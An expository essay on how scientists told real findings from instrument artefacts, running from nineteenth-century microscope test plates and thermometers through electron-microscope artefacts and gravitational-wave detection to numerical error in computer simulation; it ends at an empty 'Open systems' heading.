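Woodward's best evidence came from the thirteenth band, a coarser one in which he had correctly counted 40 lines. When the microscope resolved this band badly, photographs showed 25 clear lines in one case and 16 in another, and these looked just like the lines in the four finest bands. He had produced the false lines knowingly, and perhaps on purpose, in a band whose true count he knew. Someone who looked only at the nineteenth band had no such comparison and could easily be convinced by a sharp set of lines.

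Some months earlier, Curtis had photographed 37 lines in the sixteenth band and 40 in the seventeenth, and Woodward himself had believed, as Curtis did, that the lines were real. They explained the missing lines by supposing that the whole band was never in focus at once. When Nobert saw the photograph, he suggested that Curtis had photographed the wrong bands. All three men found a minor explanation for the discrepancy instead of concluding that the lines were false, much as Hooke had made excuses when he saw no animals in his pepper-water.

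### Abbe's limit

Counting the lines could show that a particular sighting was false, but not whether a better lens would resolve them. Abbott lists several guesses at a limit of resolution by leading British microscopists and opticians, between 75,000 and 84,000 lines to the inch, but by 1868 Woodward had counted lines at 90,000.

In 1873 Ernst Abbe, a physicist who worked with the instrument maker Carl Zeiss in Jena, explained where the limit comes from. When light of wavelength λ passes through lines a distance *d* apart, part of it goes straight on and part of it turns aside, or diffracts, at an angle θ with

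$$\sin\theta=\frac{\lambda}{d}$$

Finer lines send the diffracted light out at a wider angle. Abbe realised that a lens can form an image of the lines only if it catches the straight beam and at least one diffracted beam. If it misses the diffracted light, the lines vanish, however much the eyepiece magnifies.

The quantity that matters is therefore the width of the cone that the lens accepts. Its measure is the *numerical aperture*, *n* sin α, where α is half the angle of the cone and *n* is the refractive index of whatever lies between the specimen and the lens: 1 for air, about 1.33 for water and about 1.5 for oil. With light coming straight up, the lens catches the diffracted beam if λ/*d* is no larger than the aperture. If the light comes in at a slant, the straight beam can enter at one edge of the lens and the diffracted beam at the opposite edge, which doubles the available angle.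 The finest spacing that a lens can resolve is then

$$d=\frac{\lambda}{2\,\mathrm{NA}}$$

This explains why microscopists had found slanting light so useful. For green light of 550 nanometres, the surviving lens on Lister's 1826 microscope, with an aperture of 0.16, can separate lines about 1.7 micrometres apart (550 nanometres / (2 × 0.16)). A modern oil lens with an aperture of 1.4 reaches about 0.2 micrometres. If a maker stopped a lens down to an aperture of 0.08, the limit would be 3.4 micrometres, close to the width of Milne-Edwards's globules.

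A lens working in air can't have a numerical aperture above 1, so the finest line spacing it can resolve in green light is 0.275 micrometres. That falls between the fifteenth band on Nobert's plate, with a spacing of 0.282, and the sixteenth, at 0.265. Abbott had found that the dry lenses he listed could not resolve bands beyond the twelfth, while lenses with a film of water between the glass and the specimen resolved the fifteenth. Yet he saw no evidence that resolving such lines depended on the lens's angular aperture.

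Abbott also repeated a claim that two observers in Hull had measured up to 130,000 lines to the inch on *Amphipleura*. Such lines would be 0.195 micrometres apart. Even in violet light of 400 nanometres, near the limit of human vision, a dry lens can only resolve lines 0.2 micrometres apart, so no dry lens could have shown them, however well it was made or lit. A dry lens might just resolve the nineteenth band in blue light, and a water-immersion lens could do so more easily. Abbott reports that Woodward counted the lines in that band five times, with an average of 110,820 to the inch, against Nobert's 112,668. Abbe's formula does not settle whether Stodder and Greenleaf saw the band, but a count of its lines would have.

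Many English and American users rejected Abbe's theory for years. Hacking gives commercial rivalry as one reason, since English and American makers had long dominated the market. The theory also seemed unnecessary, because as late as 1910 the best English microscopes, which craftsmen had developed by trial and error, resolved as well as Zeiss's or better. Some of Abbe's supporters also made the theory unwelcome by seeming to imply that nobody sees through a microscope. A president of the Royal Microscopical Society, for example, declared that microscopic vision had nothing in common with ordinary sight. In 1916 Simon Gage still objected in his standard American textbook that ordinary use never involves the conditions of Abbe's experiments.

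That objection had some force, because Abbe had worked out his theory for regular lines and tissue isn't regular. But the doubters' good instruments were no evidence against the limit, since a very good lens can still have one. Hacking is right that people before Abbe justifiably believed much of what they saw, with only a poor theory of the microscope, but they couldn't say in advance which sightings to disbelieve. Historians disagree about how much this optical work changed science. Bracegirdle credits Lister's microscope with starting the research that transformed medicine by the 1850s, whereas the Whipple Museum's *The Problems with Lenses, and the 19th-century Solution* finds its direct effect on discovery unclear. Hacking gives more importance to the dyes that later made transparent tissue visible.

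### Thermometers with nothing truer to check against

Microscopists had Nobert's stated spacings, but thermometer makers had known values at only two points, the melting of ice and the boiling of water, and even those took work to establish. In the 1770s the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air. The water then reached 112.2 °C before boiling explosively. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) explains that scientists eventually got a more reliable fixed point by placing the thermometer in steam at standard pressure.

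Thermometers disagreed between the fixed points. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol one can both read 0 in ice and 100 in steam, but when the mercury one reads 50 the alcohol one reads 44. We can't check which is right by observing temperature directly. We have to infer it from something else, such as the length of a mercury column. This requires a law connecting the two, but to test the law we would need to know the temperature already. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

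De Luc tried to get round the problem by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, which should give a temperature exactly halfway between, or 40 on his 80-degree scale. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, and the chemist John Dalton, among others, rejected that assumption.

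In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked for less. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, then all thermometers of that type must agree with one another in the same conditions. Chang calls this property *comparability*. To test it, Regnault varied the construction and compared the readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, reproduces his results for mercury in two kinds of glass:

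| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The glass expands too, and different glasses expand differently, so at 350 °C the two mercury thermometers were 6.5 degrees apart. Regnault then compared two air thermometers, which measure temperature by the pressure of the air inside them. He filled one to a pressure of 763 mm of mercury at 0 °C and the other to 583 mm. Up to about 340 °C they never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. He said that above 100 °C he would use only the air thermometer.

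### Why agreement helped, and how far

Chang argues that Regnault escaped the circle because his test needs no true temperature and almost no theory of heat. It relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical quantity can't have two values in the same situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one of them is wrong, whatever heat turns out to be. But when De Luc's mixtures gave an unexpected reading, the fault might have been in the thermometer or in his assumption about water.

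Regnault used mercury thermometers, the type he was discrediting, to measure the temperature of the thin tubes in his air thermometer. Chang thinks this was legitimate, because the tubes held little air, mercury thermometers worked well at the modest temperatures there, and the test was whether the final readings agreed, however Regnault had obtained them.

Regnault's test can eliminate a type of thermometer, but it can't show that the surviving type is correct. If the pressure of air rose with true temperature along a slightly bent curve, and the curve were the same at every density, two air thermometers filled to different pressures would agree at every temperature and be wrong by the same amount. The comparison could detect only errors that change with the amount of air, so the thermometers were independent only in that limited respect.

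Regnault had some evidence that this danger was real, because a thermometer filled with a different gas read about 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer near 320 °C. Chang also points out that Regnault would have had no verdict if two types of thermometer had passed the test but disagreed with each other, or if no type had passed. Regnault could also have kept varying the construction indefinitely, so he had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

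Agreement between different types of thermometer is stronger evidence, since their errors are more independent. Claude Pouillet, another French physicist, measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical one made of two metals, and several filled with alcohol, and the results converged at about −40 °C. Hacking later defended microscopes in the same way, by comparing instruments that use unrelated physics. But none of Pouillet's instruments had a secure scale that far below zero, and Chang makes a similar complaint about the methods that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century scientists used to measure furnace heat: in the words of the NYU notes, "their main strength was in their agreement with each other."

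William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature in a way that doesn't depend on any particular substance. He and James Joule then connected this definition to real thermometers through experiments on gases. According to the nineteenth-century paper *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, they established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with Thomson's scale. Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists begin with a standard they can't fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

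## Electron microscopes and gravitational-wave detectors, 1940 to 2015

An electron microscope forms an image with a beam of electrons instead of light. Electrons accelerated through 100,000 volts have a wavelength about 150,000 times shorter than that of green light, so Abbe's limit, which ties resolution to wavelength, was no longer an obstacle. From the 1940s, biologists could see parts of the cell that no light microscope could resolve, so they often had no other instrument to check the images against.

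Biologists needed a way to check their pictures, because the kind of electron microscope they used can't image a living cell. The beam needs a vacuum, in which the cell's water would boil away, and it barely penetrates solid matter. Biologists therefore *fixed* the cell first, usually by soaking it in osmium tetroxide, a chemical that reacts with fats and proteins and holds them in place. They then replaced the water with alcohol and the alcohol with liquid resin, let the resin harden, and cut slices less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick. Osmium is a heavy metal and scatters electrons, so the dark lines in the picture are largely where osmium has settled. If the soaking rearranges the cell, the altered structures look just like natural anatomy in the picture.

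### The Golgi apparatus

In 1898 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi reported a dark network inside nerve cells that he had stained with silver. Other microscopists used silver or osmium and found something similar in many kinds of cell, but its shape and position varied so much that some thought the metals were settling on different structures in different cells. Serious doubts that it was a single structure lasted into the late 1950s. Marilyn Farquhar and George Palade, who both studied the Golgi apparatus, tell its history in Gall, Porter and Siekevitz's *Discovery in Cell Biology* (1981).

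The first electron micrographs showed a distinctive region where the Golgi apparatus was expected, but no more detail than light microscopes had. In 1954 four papers, one of them co-written by Farquhar, described flattened layers there. Farquhar and Palade mostly credit two of the other researchers, Dalton and Felix, with convincing people. Dalton and Felix found that different types of cell had the same components (layers, small bubbles and larger ones) in different proportions, which explained why earlier microscopists had drawn such different things. They also showed that the old osmium stain left its metal inside the newly described layers.

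The two kinds of evidence were less independent than they look, since osmium tetroxide was also the usual fixative for the electron microscope. Even so, the most stubborn sceptics had accepted that the Golgi apparatus was real by 1963. Most of the evidence that didn't depend on osmium came later. Biologists used radioactive labels to follow newly made proteins through the layers. Biochemists broke cells open, separated the contents, and found that the enzyme galactosyltransferase seemed to belong to the Golgi membranes alone, so they could measure how much of the apparatus a sample contained without using a microscope. An early attempt at separation in 1954 had wrongly appeared to show DNA in the apparatus because carbohydrates interfered with the chemical test.

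### The mesosome

Bacteria are so small that light microscopes showed almost nothing inside them. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James used an electron microscope to find a body made of membrane in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium*, and he named it the mesosome. Woutera van Iterson, who ran the electron microscopy laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, thought these bodies were the bacterial version of mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in larger cells. Others thought they had a role in heredity. In 1963 François Jacob and colleagues proposed that a bacterium attaches its two copies of DNA to the membrane and pulls them apart by growing new membrane between them. Mesosomes seemed to touch the DNA in the micrographs, so Antoinette Ryter proposed that they tied the DNA to the membrane and split in two along with the DNA.

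Nanne Nanninga, a young researcher in van Iterson's laboratory, examined bacteria by *freeze-fracture*, which Hans Moor and colleagues in Zurich had invented a few years earlier. The method requires no chemical fixative. The microscopist freezes the cell alive, cracks it open in a vacuum, and evaporates platinum onto the broken surface at an angle, so metal collects on one side of each bump and leaves a shadow on the other. The metal film then goes into the microscope without the cell. Moor found that frozen yeast could go on growing after it thawed, a good sign that freezing did little damage.

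Interpreting the pictures was harder. Moor thought the crack ran along one face or the other of a membrane, while Daniel Branton argued in 1966 that it split the membrane down the middle. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, recalls making metal films of both halves of the same broken bacterium. To find that bacterium in both films, Nanninga printed each at about ten square metres, laid the prints on the library floor, and walked over them with a pointer. This work supported Branton's view.

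Nanninga's first paper on frozen *Bacillus subtilis*, *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching* (1968), still described mesosomes. Nanninga later reached a different conclusion, which a 1971 paper set out in a diagram. Cells frozen without fixation didn't show mesosomes, but cells soaked in osmium tetroxide before freezing did. The freezing, cracking and microscope were the same for both, which suggested that the osmium produced the mesosomes. But the comparison didn't rule out that mesosomes were real and too delicate to survive freezing unless osmium toughened them first.

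At conferences Nanninga met "disbelief and sometimes outspoken hostility". The 1971 paper ended by advising only some care about mesosomes in fixed cells, which Nanninga says was softer than his real opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, several later experiments showed that the fixatives themselves damage membranes. In 1983 Dubochet, McDowell and colleagues examined frozen bacteria with the water still in them, in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*. They confirmed that mesosomes were artefacts and reported that large numbers of them appear during osmium fixation.

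The same study shows why a structure's absence from frozen cells isn't enough to prove that it isn't real. The region that holds a bacterium's DNA was sharp in fixed cells but a vague patch in growing cells that the team had only frozen. Nobody concluded that bacteria have no DNA, because chemistry and genetics had already established that they do. The mesosome had much less support of that kind. Biologists could isolate nuclei and mitochondria from broken cells, but according to the encyclopedia they never isolated a mesosome.

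*Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports that similar membranes still appear, often in *Bacillus subtilis* grown for twelve hours with a toxic compound, though they were not conspicuous in untreated bacteria. Biologists now treat them as a sign that a drug has disturbed the cell membrane.

### Dots in the same square

In a laboratory that studied blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, Hacking learned how scientists tell real structures from artefacts. A low-power electron microscope shows small dark dots in platelets, called dense bodies. The dots appear without staining, but the electron beam might still have produced them.

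In *Microscopes*, Hacking describes a test of whether dots seen in platelets under the electron microscope were real. The researchers mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid whose squares carried letters, and photographed them with the electron microscope. They chose slices with striking arrangements of dots, treated them with a fluorescent stain, and used the letters to find the same piece of the same cell under a light microscope. The dots were in the same places. Hacking's teacher, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that they were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes of looking at the finished pictures.

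The electron microscope shows where the slice blocks electrons, and the fluorescence microscope shows where a dye absorbs light and emits light of another colour. These processes have almost nothing in common, so Hacking says it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly created the same false pattern. Suppose a slice has 100 places where a dot could appear and the first microscope shows five dots. A second microscope that scattered five false dots at random would match all of them about once in 75 million tries.

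Hacking concludes only that something in the platelet is responsible for the dots. He doesn't say what dense bodies are or rely on any theory about them. He also thinks that a user needs little theory of the microscope. He tells of chemists who believed that images of ring-shaped molecules were a kind of shadow. Physicists later decided that the images came from diffraction instead, but the chemists went on trusting the images.

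Hacking's second argument from the grid is that its makers know what it should look like. They draw it large in ink, shrink the drawing photographically, and deposit metal on the result. They can therefore test any microscope by checking whether it shows the pattern they drew, and about a dozen kinds do. Nobert's plates could serve as such a test only for people who trusted his secret method of ruling them.

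Hacking admits that agreement is "not conclusive reason" to believe in a structure. The 75 million in his own example depends on the second microscope's errors being unrelated to the first's. But both microscopes imaged the same slices, so if the slicing had damaged the platelets, both would have shown the damage. Using microscopes that rely on unrelated physics protects against errors made by the microscopes, but not against errors made while preparing the slices.

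### Whether the mesosome defeats the argument

In 1993 the historian Nicolas Rasmussen used the mesosome to argue that agreement between methods is not a reliable sign that a structure is real. For about 15 years, microscopists prepared bacteria in a variety of ways and took the results as evidence for the mesosome, but they eventually decided that their preparations had created it. Rasmussen reasoned that a reliable sign should not have misled them for so long.

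Sylvia Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* (1994) that a fuller reading of the papers supports the opposite conclusion. Philosophers call a result *robust* if independent methods agree on it. Culp argued that the more robust body of evidence eventually went against the mesosome and that the microscopists were right to follow it. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga has argued that replies like this face a general difficulty, because when the evidence conflicts, someone has to say which side is more robust, and nobody has found a way to measure that.

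In *Mesosomes* (1999), Hudson argues that microscopists judged each image by whether the process that produced it was reliable, not by how many methods agreed. They came to believe that chemical fixation was unreliable because they learned how it altered membranes.

Hudson's account fits the record best. The variety of methods that impressed Rasmussen was mostly superficial, because bacteria were too small for light microscopes and most of the preparations used a chemical fixative. Methods that share a fixative have strongly correlated errors, so agreement among ten of them is little better evidence than one result. The mesosome is therefore a poor counterexample to Hacking's argument, which relied on two microscopes that had little in common. Nanninga's 1968 paper is the best evidence on Rasmussen's side, since it found mesosomes with a really different technique. Culp is right that the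 methods without fixation came to count against the mesosome. But the most telling comparison was an ordinary experiment about cause and effect, which used a single method, freeze-fracture, with and without osmium.

None of this explains why the argument took so long. Nanninga had made the comparison by 1971, but the field gave up the mesosome only in the early to middle 1980s. Van Iterson, the head of Nanninga's laboratory, had published a well-known interpretation of mesosomes, and in *The Bacterial Nucleoid* a colleague remembers Nanninga as the sceptic there. Loyalty and embarrassment probably delayed the decision, but they don't explain why the field rejected the mesosome.

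### Weber's bars

Rasmussen compared the mesosome with another disputed discovery, that of gravitational waves, in which scientists disagreed even about which experiments were good. General relativity predicts that violent events in space send out these waves, which stretch and squeeze everything they pass through by tiny amounts. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with an aluminium cylinder about a metre and a half long and weighing more than a tonne. He hung it in a vacuum and glued crystals around its middle to turn vibration into voltage. A passing wave should make the bar ring very faintly at about 1,660 cycles a second.

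The bar rings anyway, because its atoms are warm and always moving. Weber therefore built a second detector at Argonne, near Chicago, about 1,000 km away, and looked for moments when both bars jumped together. Some of these coincidences happen by chance. Suppose each bar jumps at random 100 times a day, and the analyst counts any two jumps within half a second of each other. With *R* as each bar's rate and τ as the half-second, chance coincidences occur at a rate of

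$$2R^2\tau = \frac{2\times100\times100\times0.5}{86{,}400}\approx 0.12\ \text{per day}$$

or about one every nine days. Weber had a better way to find this number than calculating it. He delayed one bar's signal before comparing it with the other's. A real wave would no longer line up, so any remaining coincidences had to be accidents. If there were more coincidences without the delay than with it, something was affecting both bars at once.

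In 1969 Weber announced that he had found such an excess. A year later he reported that it was largest when the bars were best placed to pick up waves from the centre of the galaxy. Theorists doubted this, because waves that strong would have meant the galaxy was turning its mass into energy at a rate it could not have kept up for long. By 1975 groups at IBM, Bell Laboratories, Rochester, Glasgow, Moscow, Munich and Frascati had built their own detectors, and none had confirmed Weber's claim.

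Weber could answer that none of these was an exact copy of his detector. He and his critics also analysed their signals differently. His preferred program, the *non-linear algorithm*, looked only for changes in the bar's energy. Most critics preferred the *linear algorithm*, which also used changes in the timing of the vibration. To compare the two, physicists calibrated the bars with short pulses of known energy, and the linear algorithm was clearly better at finding them. Weber accepted this, but he pointed out that the non-linear algorithm gave him more coincidences and concluded that real waves must have a different shape from the pulses.

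### Collins against Franklin

Collins interviewed the physicists during the dispute and made it the main example of the experimenters' regress in *Changing Order* (1985). He found that they disagreed about which detectors were well built and which differences between them mattered. When they explained whom they believed, they mentioned people's reputations, the size and prestige of their universities, their nationality, and how they presented their results. Every negative result had a weakness that a determined supporter could point to. In Collins's account, no single experiment was decisive, and opinion hardened after the IBM physicist Richard Garwin attacked Weber's work openly and forcefully.

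An injected pulse shows that a detector can find signals like that pulse. Collins pointed out that no one had ever detected a gravitational wave, so using the pulses to rank the detectors meant assuming that a wave would affect the bar in much the same way. In Collins's view, Weber gave up the freedom to say that the waves were something stranger when he agreed to the calibration.

Franklin disagrees. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, he describes strategies that give scientists good reasons to believe a result, and in a 1994 paper on the regress he argued that Weber's critics had used them. The critics also ran the non-linear algorithm on their own data and still found no waves. Ronald Drever in Glasgow tested how his detector responded to pulses of various shapes and lengths, searched his data for longer pulses, and found none.

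The same gap between test signal and target arises in more ordinary work. Gandenberger's *Producing a Robust Body of Data with a Single Technique* describes how Joseph Erlanger, Herbert Gasser and George Bishop first recorded nerve impulses with a cathode-ray oscillograph in 1921. They calibrated it with steady voltages, but voltages in a nerve change within thousandths of a second. Their evidence that it could keep up came from alternating currents of known frequency and from a sudden 15-millivolt step, which the oscillograph followed almost at once. An older instrument took about six thousandths of a second to respond fully. None of these signals was a nerve impulse, but together they left few ways for the oscillograph to record one inaccurately.

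Franklin also relies on errors that the critics found in Weber's analysis. David Douglass at Rochester discovered that a programming mistake had produced nearly all the coincidences on one of Weber's tapes from June 1973. Weber had also reported an excess of coincidences between his own bar and Douglass's, but the two records were about four hours out of step because the laboratories used different time conventions. Garwin suspected that Weber picked his threshold for a jump after seeing which one gave the largest excess, and he used simulated noise to show that this would produce an excess even without a signal.

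These errors are the best answer to Collins. An analysis that finds simultaneous events in records made four hours apart is wrong whether or not gravitational waves exist, so the critics could discover the fault without running into the regress. Collins is still right that the pulses relied on an assumption, and he may be right about why so many physicists stopped listening to Weber when they did. The pulses could not rule out every imaginable wave, but they made Weber's explanation depend on a kind of wave that nobody had predicted and that only his analysis could find.

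### LIGO and the sealed envelope

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) uses light instead of a ringing bar. A laser beam splits and travels down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. Mirrors send the light back and the two halves recombine. A gravitational wave lengthens one arm while it shortens the other, which changes the brightness of the recombined light.

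LIGO has two such detectors, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, about 3,000 km apart. A wave moving at the speed of light must reach both within 10 milliseconds of each other. Hacking's platelets were examined with instruments that relied on different physics, whereas LIGO's detectors rely on the same physics in different places. A passing lorry or a faulty cable will usually disturb only one detector, but a mistake in the design, or in the software that searches the data, could affect both.

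The physicists test the detectors by pushing the mirrors to imitate a wave, much as their predecessors had sent pulses into the bars. From 2007 they also used this method to test their analysts. A few people had permission to inject a fake signal into both detectors and keep it secret until the analysis was finished. The analysts noticed one such signal in September 2007 but judged it too weak to announce as a discovery. In September 2010 they saw a much clearer signal, which they nicknamed the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. They studied it for about six months and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011 they opened an envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

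A *blind injection* tests parts of the process that ordinary calibration leaves out, including whether a large group of people can recognise a signal, argue about it and agree on how sure to be. Because any candidate might be fake, the analysts also had less reason to want a particular answer. Collins's point about calibration still applies, because the fake waves had the shape that general relativity predicts, but relying on that prediction was much safer by then. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered two dead stars orbiting each other, and over the following decades the orbit shrank at the rate expected if the pair were losing energy to gravitational waves.

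On 14 September 2015, both LIGO detectors recorded a wave whose frequency rose from about 35 to 250 cycles a second in a fifth of a second. It reached Livingston about 7 milliseconds before Hanford. At its peak it changed the length of the detectors' arms by roughly 1/400 of the width of a proton. Many members of the collaboration assumed it was another test, but the people in charge of injecting fake signals confirmed that they had not injected one, and records showed no artificial push on the mirrors.

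To estimate how often noise alone could imitate such a signal, the analysts took 16 days of data and shifted one detector's record against the other's in steps of a tenth of a second. A real wave could not line up in both records after a shift that long, so every match in the shifted data was an accident. The 16 days allowed about 14 million different shifts, each equivalent to another 16 days of observing, for a total of about 608,000 years. No accidental match was as strong as the real one. Because the analysts had searched for three classes of signal, they divided by three and reported that noise would produce such an event less than once in 203,000 years. This method refined the delay that Weber had used on his two bars.

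## Computer simulation, 1945 to today

A computer simulation works out step by step what a system would do if it followed given rules. Unlike LIGO, whose mirrors move when a gravitational wave passes, a simulation receives nothing from the system it represents, so its output depends only on the rules, numbers and instructions that people put in. A surprising output may be a real consequence of the physics, but it could also come from rounding error or a mistake in the program.

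In 1948 physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory wanted to know how neutrons multiply in an exploding atomic bomb, but they couldn't solve the equations. They used a *Monte Carlo* method, which follows individual particles and uses random numbers to decide what happens to each one. Haigh, Priestley and Rope describe in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* how Klara von Neumann, her husband John and Nicholas Metropolis ran the calculation on ENIAC, an early electronic computer in Maryland. Each punched card represented one neutron. The program chose at random how far the neutron travelled and whether it then bounced off a nucleus, was absorbed by one or split one, and it punched new cards for the result.

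The random numbers in ENIAC's bomb simulations were not really random. ENIAC made each one by squaring the previous number and keeping the middle digits, and such a sequence can get stuck. For example, 2500 squared, written with eight digits, is 06250000, whose middle four digits are 2500 again. A simulation that used a stuck sequence would show a pattern that came from the arithmetic rather than the bomb.

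The first run, in April and May 1948, was mainly a test of the method. For the second, Klara von Neumann wrote out a program of about 840 instructions, with notes beside them tracing typical values through the steps. An error still got through, and in February 1949 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote to John von Neumann that one problem had come out wrong and needed repeating.

Physicists could compare fission calculations with a working reactor. But the historian Peter Galison points out that hydrogen bomb designers had no controlled fusion to study, so they ran their "experiments" on a computer.

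### A string that would not settle

A few years later Ulam, Enrico Fermi and John Pasta used MANIAC, the computer at Los Alamos, to simulate a vibrating string. Mary Tsingou wrote and ran the program, though Dauxois (2008) notes in *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam, and a mysterious lady* that she went unrecognized for decades. The program treated the string as up to 64 points joined by springs. If each spring pulls exactly in proportion to its stretch, a string that starts as a single smooth arch keeps vibrating in that shape for ever. Physicists call such a shape a *mode*. The group added an extra force about a tenth as strong as the main one and expected it to spread the energy gradually over all the modes.

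Fermi, Pasta and Ulam (1955) report in *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I* that the energy moved into the second mode, then the third, and stayed among the first few instead of spreading across all of them. At one point the second mode had more energy than all the others together. Later the first mode's energy returned to within one per cent of its starting value.

The group checked that the total energy stayed constant, as it should. They also ran some cases without the extra force, where theory gives the answer, and the program was right to within about one per cent after 10,000 steps or more. This second check did not test the code for the extra force, which produced the surprise, but a serious mistake there would probably have disturbed the total energy. Rounding error is also an unlikely explanation, because small random errors should scatter the energy among the modes, not gather it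 back into the first. In 1965 Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal explained the energy's return by showing that a closely related equation produces solitary waves that pass through one another and keep their shape.

### Rounding as noise

John von Neumann and the mathematician Herman Goldstine tried to work out in advance how much error rounding could cause. Their paper *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order* (1947) separates four sources of error: the equations simplify the world, the measured data are inexact, the computer replaces continuous change with finite steps, and it rounds its numbers.

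Multiplying two ten-digit numbers gives a twenty-digit product, which a ten-digit machine has to round to ten digits. The same two numbers always give the same rounding error, but the errors follow such a complicated pattern that von Neumann and Goldstine treated them as random "noise", like the electrical noise in an older analogue machine. Each rounding is wrong by at most half a unit in the last digit, so when a calculation adds up *m* products, the total error can't exceed 0.5*m* units. If the errors are random and independent, many of them cancel, and the typical total is only about 0.29√*m* units.

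A single problem on the new machines was expected to need about ten million multiplications. If all the products went into one sum, the rounding errors could add up to five million units in the last digit, but would typically come to about 900. In ten-digit arithmetic, the worst case would spoil the fourth decimal place, while the typical error would spoil only the eighth.

They used the worst-case figures anyway, because they wanted a proof. Their problem was inverting a matrix, a table of numbers, which amounts to solving many linear equations at once. They concluded that inverting matrices with 15, 50 and 150 rows would usually lose 8, 10 and 12 digits of precision. A ten-digit machine therefore could not guarantee any correct digits for 50 rows, but anyone who wanted three correct digits now knew to carry thirteen.

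### The right answer to a slightly different question

Some mathematicians in 1946 were much more pessimistic, believing that the error in solving *n* equations would grow in proportion to 4ⁿ. For 18 equations that is a factor of nearly 70 billion, enough to make every digit of a ten-digit calculation unreliable.

In *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst* (1970), James Wilkinson of Britain's National Physical Laboratory recalls solving twelve equations on a desk calculator during the war, working to ten decimals. The numbers shrank so much during the calculation that he expected at most six correct figures. When he put his answers back into the original equations, all twelve came out right to ten figures. After the war he tackled 18 equations with three colleagues, including Alan Turing, who was convinced they would fail. The same thing happened, and a further refinement showed that the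 first answers had been correct to almost six figures.

A pair of equations shows how an inaccurate answer can fit so well:

$$x+y=2,\qquad x+1.0001\,y=2.0001$$

The equations *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.0001*y* = 2.0001 have the solution *x* = 1, *y* = 1. If a computer returned *x* = 2, *y* = 0, the first equation would hold exactly and the second would be off by only 0.0001. This wrong answer would be exactly right if the last number were 2.0000 instead of 2.0001. The *forward error* is the distance from the true answer, here 1 in each unknown. The *backward error* is the change to the problem that would make the computed answer exact, here 0.0001.

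A method is good if it gives a tiny backward error. If its answer is still far off, the problem is too sensitive to its data. If the 2.0001 had come from a measurement accurate to three decimals, even perfect arithmetic couldn't have determined *x* and *y*.

Turing changed his mind. Turing, in *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes*, reported that the errors were "normally quite moderate". According to Urschel, in *Numerical Stability in Gaussian Elimination*, von Neumann and Goldstine had proved their result only for a special class of matrix, and Wilkinson gave the fuller analysis in 1961. The standard method splits a table *A* into two triangular ones, *L* and *U*. In the modern version of the result, the rounded *L* and *U* are exact for a slightly different table *A* + *H*, where, ignoring much smaller terms,

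$$|H|\le 2(n-1)\,u\,\bigl(|A|+|L|\,|U|\bigr)$$

and *u* is the machine's relative rounding error. The user can calculate everything on the right after the run, so the size of the rounding error is no longer a matter of opinion.

Urschel also gives a direct test in which a computer solved 1,000 equations in 0.01 seconds with ordinary rounding. Solving them exactly, with whole-number fractions, took almost 40 minutes, and the rounded answer differed from the exact one by about four parts in ten trillion.

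### Refining the grid

In most simulations of air, water or heat, finite steps cause more error than rounding. The program divides space into cells and calculates one value for each. Smaller cells give a more accurate answer, but halving the cell width in three dimensions multiplies the number of cells by eight. The engineer needs to know how large the error is on the finest grid the computer can handle.

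If the cells are small enough, the error is roughly *Chᵖ*, where *h* is the cell width, *C* is a constant and *p* is the *order* of the method. Suppose three runs, each with cells half as wide as the last, give 1.160, 1.040 and 1.010. The answer changes by 0.120 and then by 0.030, which is four times less. Since halving *h* divides the error by 2ᵖ,

$$p=\frac{\ln(0.120/0.030)}{\ln 2}=2$$

and the method is *second-order*. The error now falls to a quarter with each halving, so the last change of 0.030 is three times the error that remains. That error is 0.010, and the answer on an infinitely fine grid would be 1.010 − 0.010 = 1.000. The engineer has found both the limit and the error without knowing the true answer.

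Patrick Roache proposed a standard way of reporting such results, the *grid convergence index*, in *Perspective*. It multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor, usually 1.25 with three grids. Here that gives a band of about 1.2 per cent around 1.010.

Simulations of real flows can converge more slowly than theory predicts. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on NASA's website, calculates the pressure in an aircraft's air intake on three grids, which gave 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The method was second-order in theory, but the observed order was 1.79, a difference the tutorial attributes mostly to factors such as uneven cells and shock waves. The estimated limit was 0.9713, with an error band of about 0.1 per cent.

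An observed order far below the expected one can reveal a bug, but it may also mean that the cells are still too large for the formula to apply. David Lockard of NASA cites a finding that some flow simulations show the expected order only once the error is as small as 0.1 per cent. At that level of error, an engineer has little need for the test.

### Open systems

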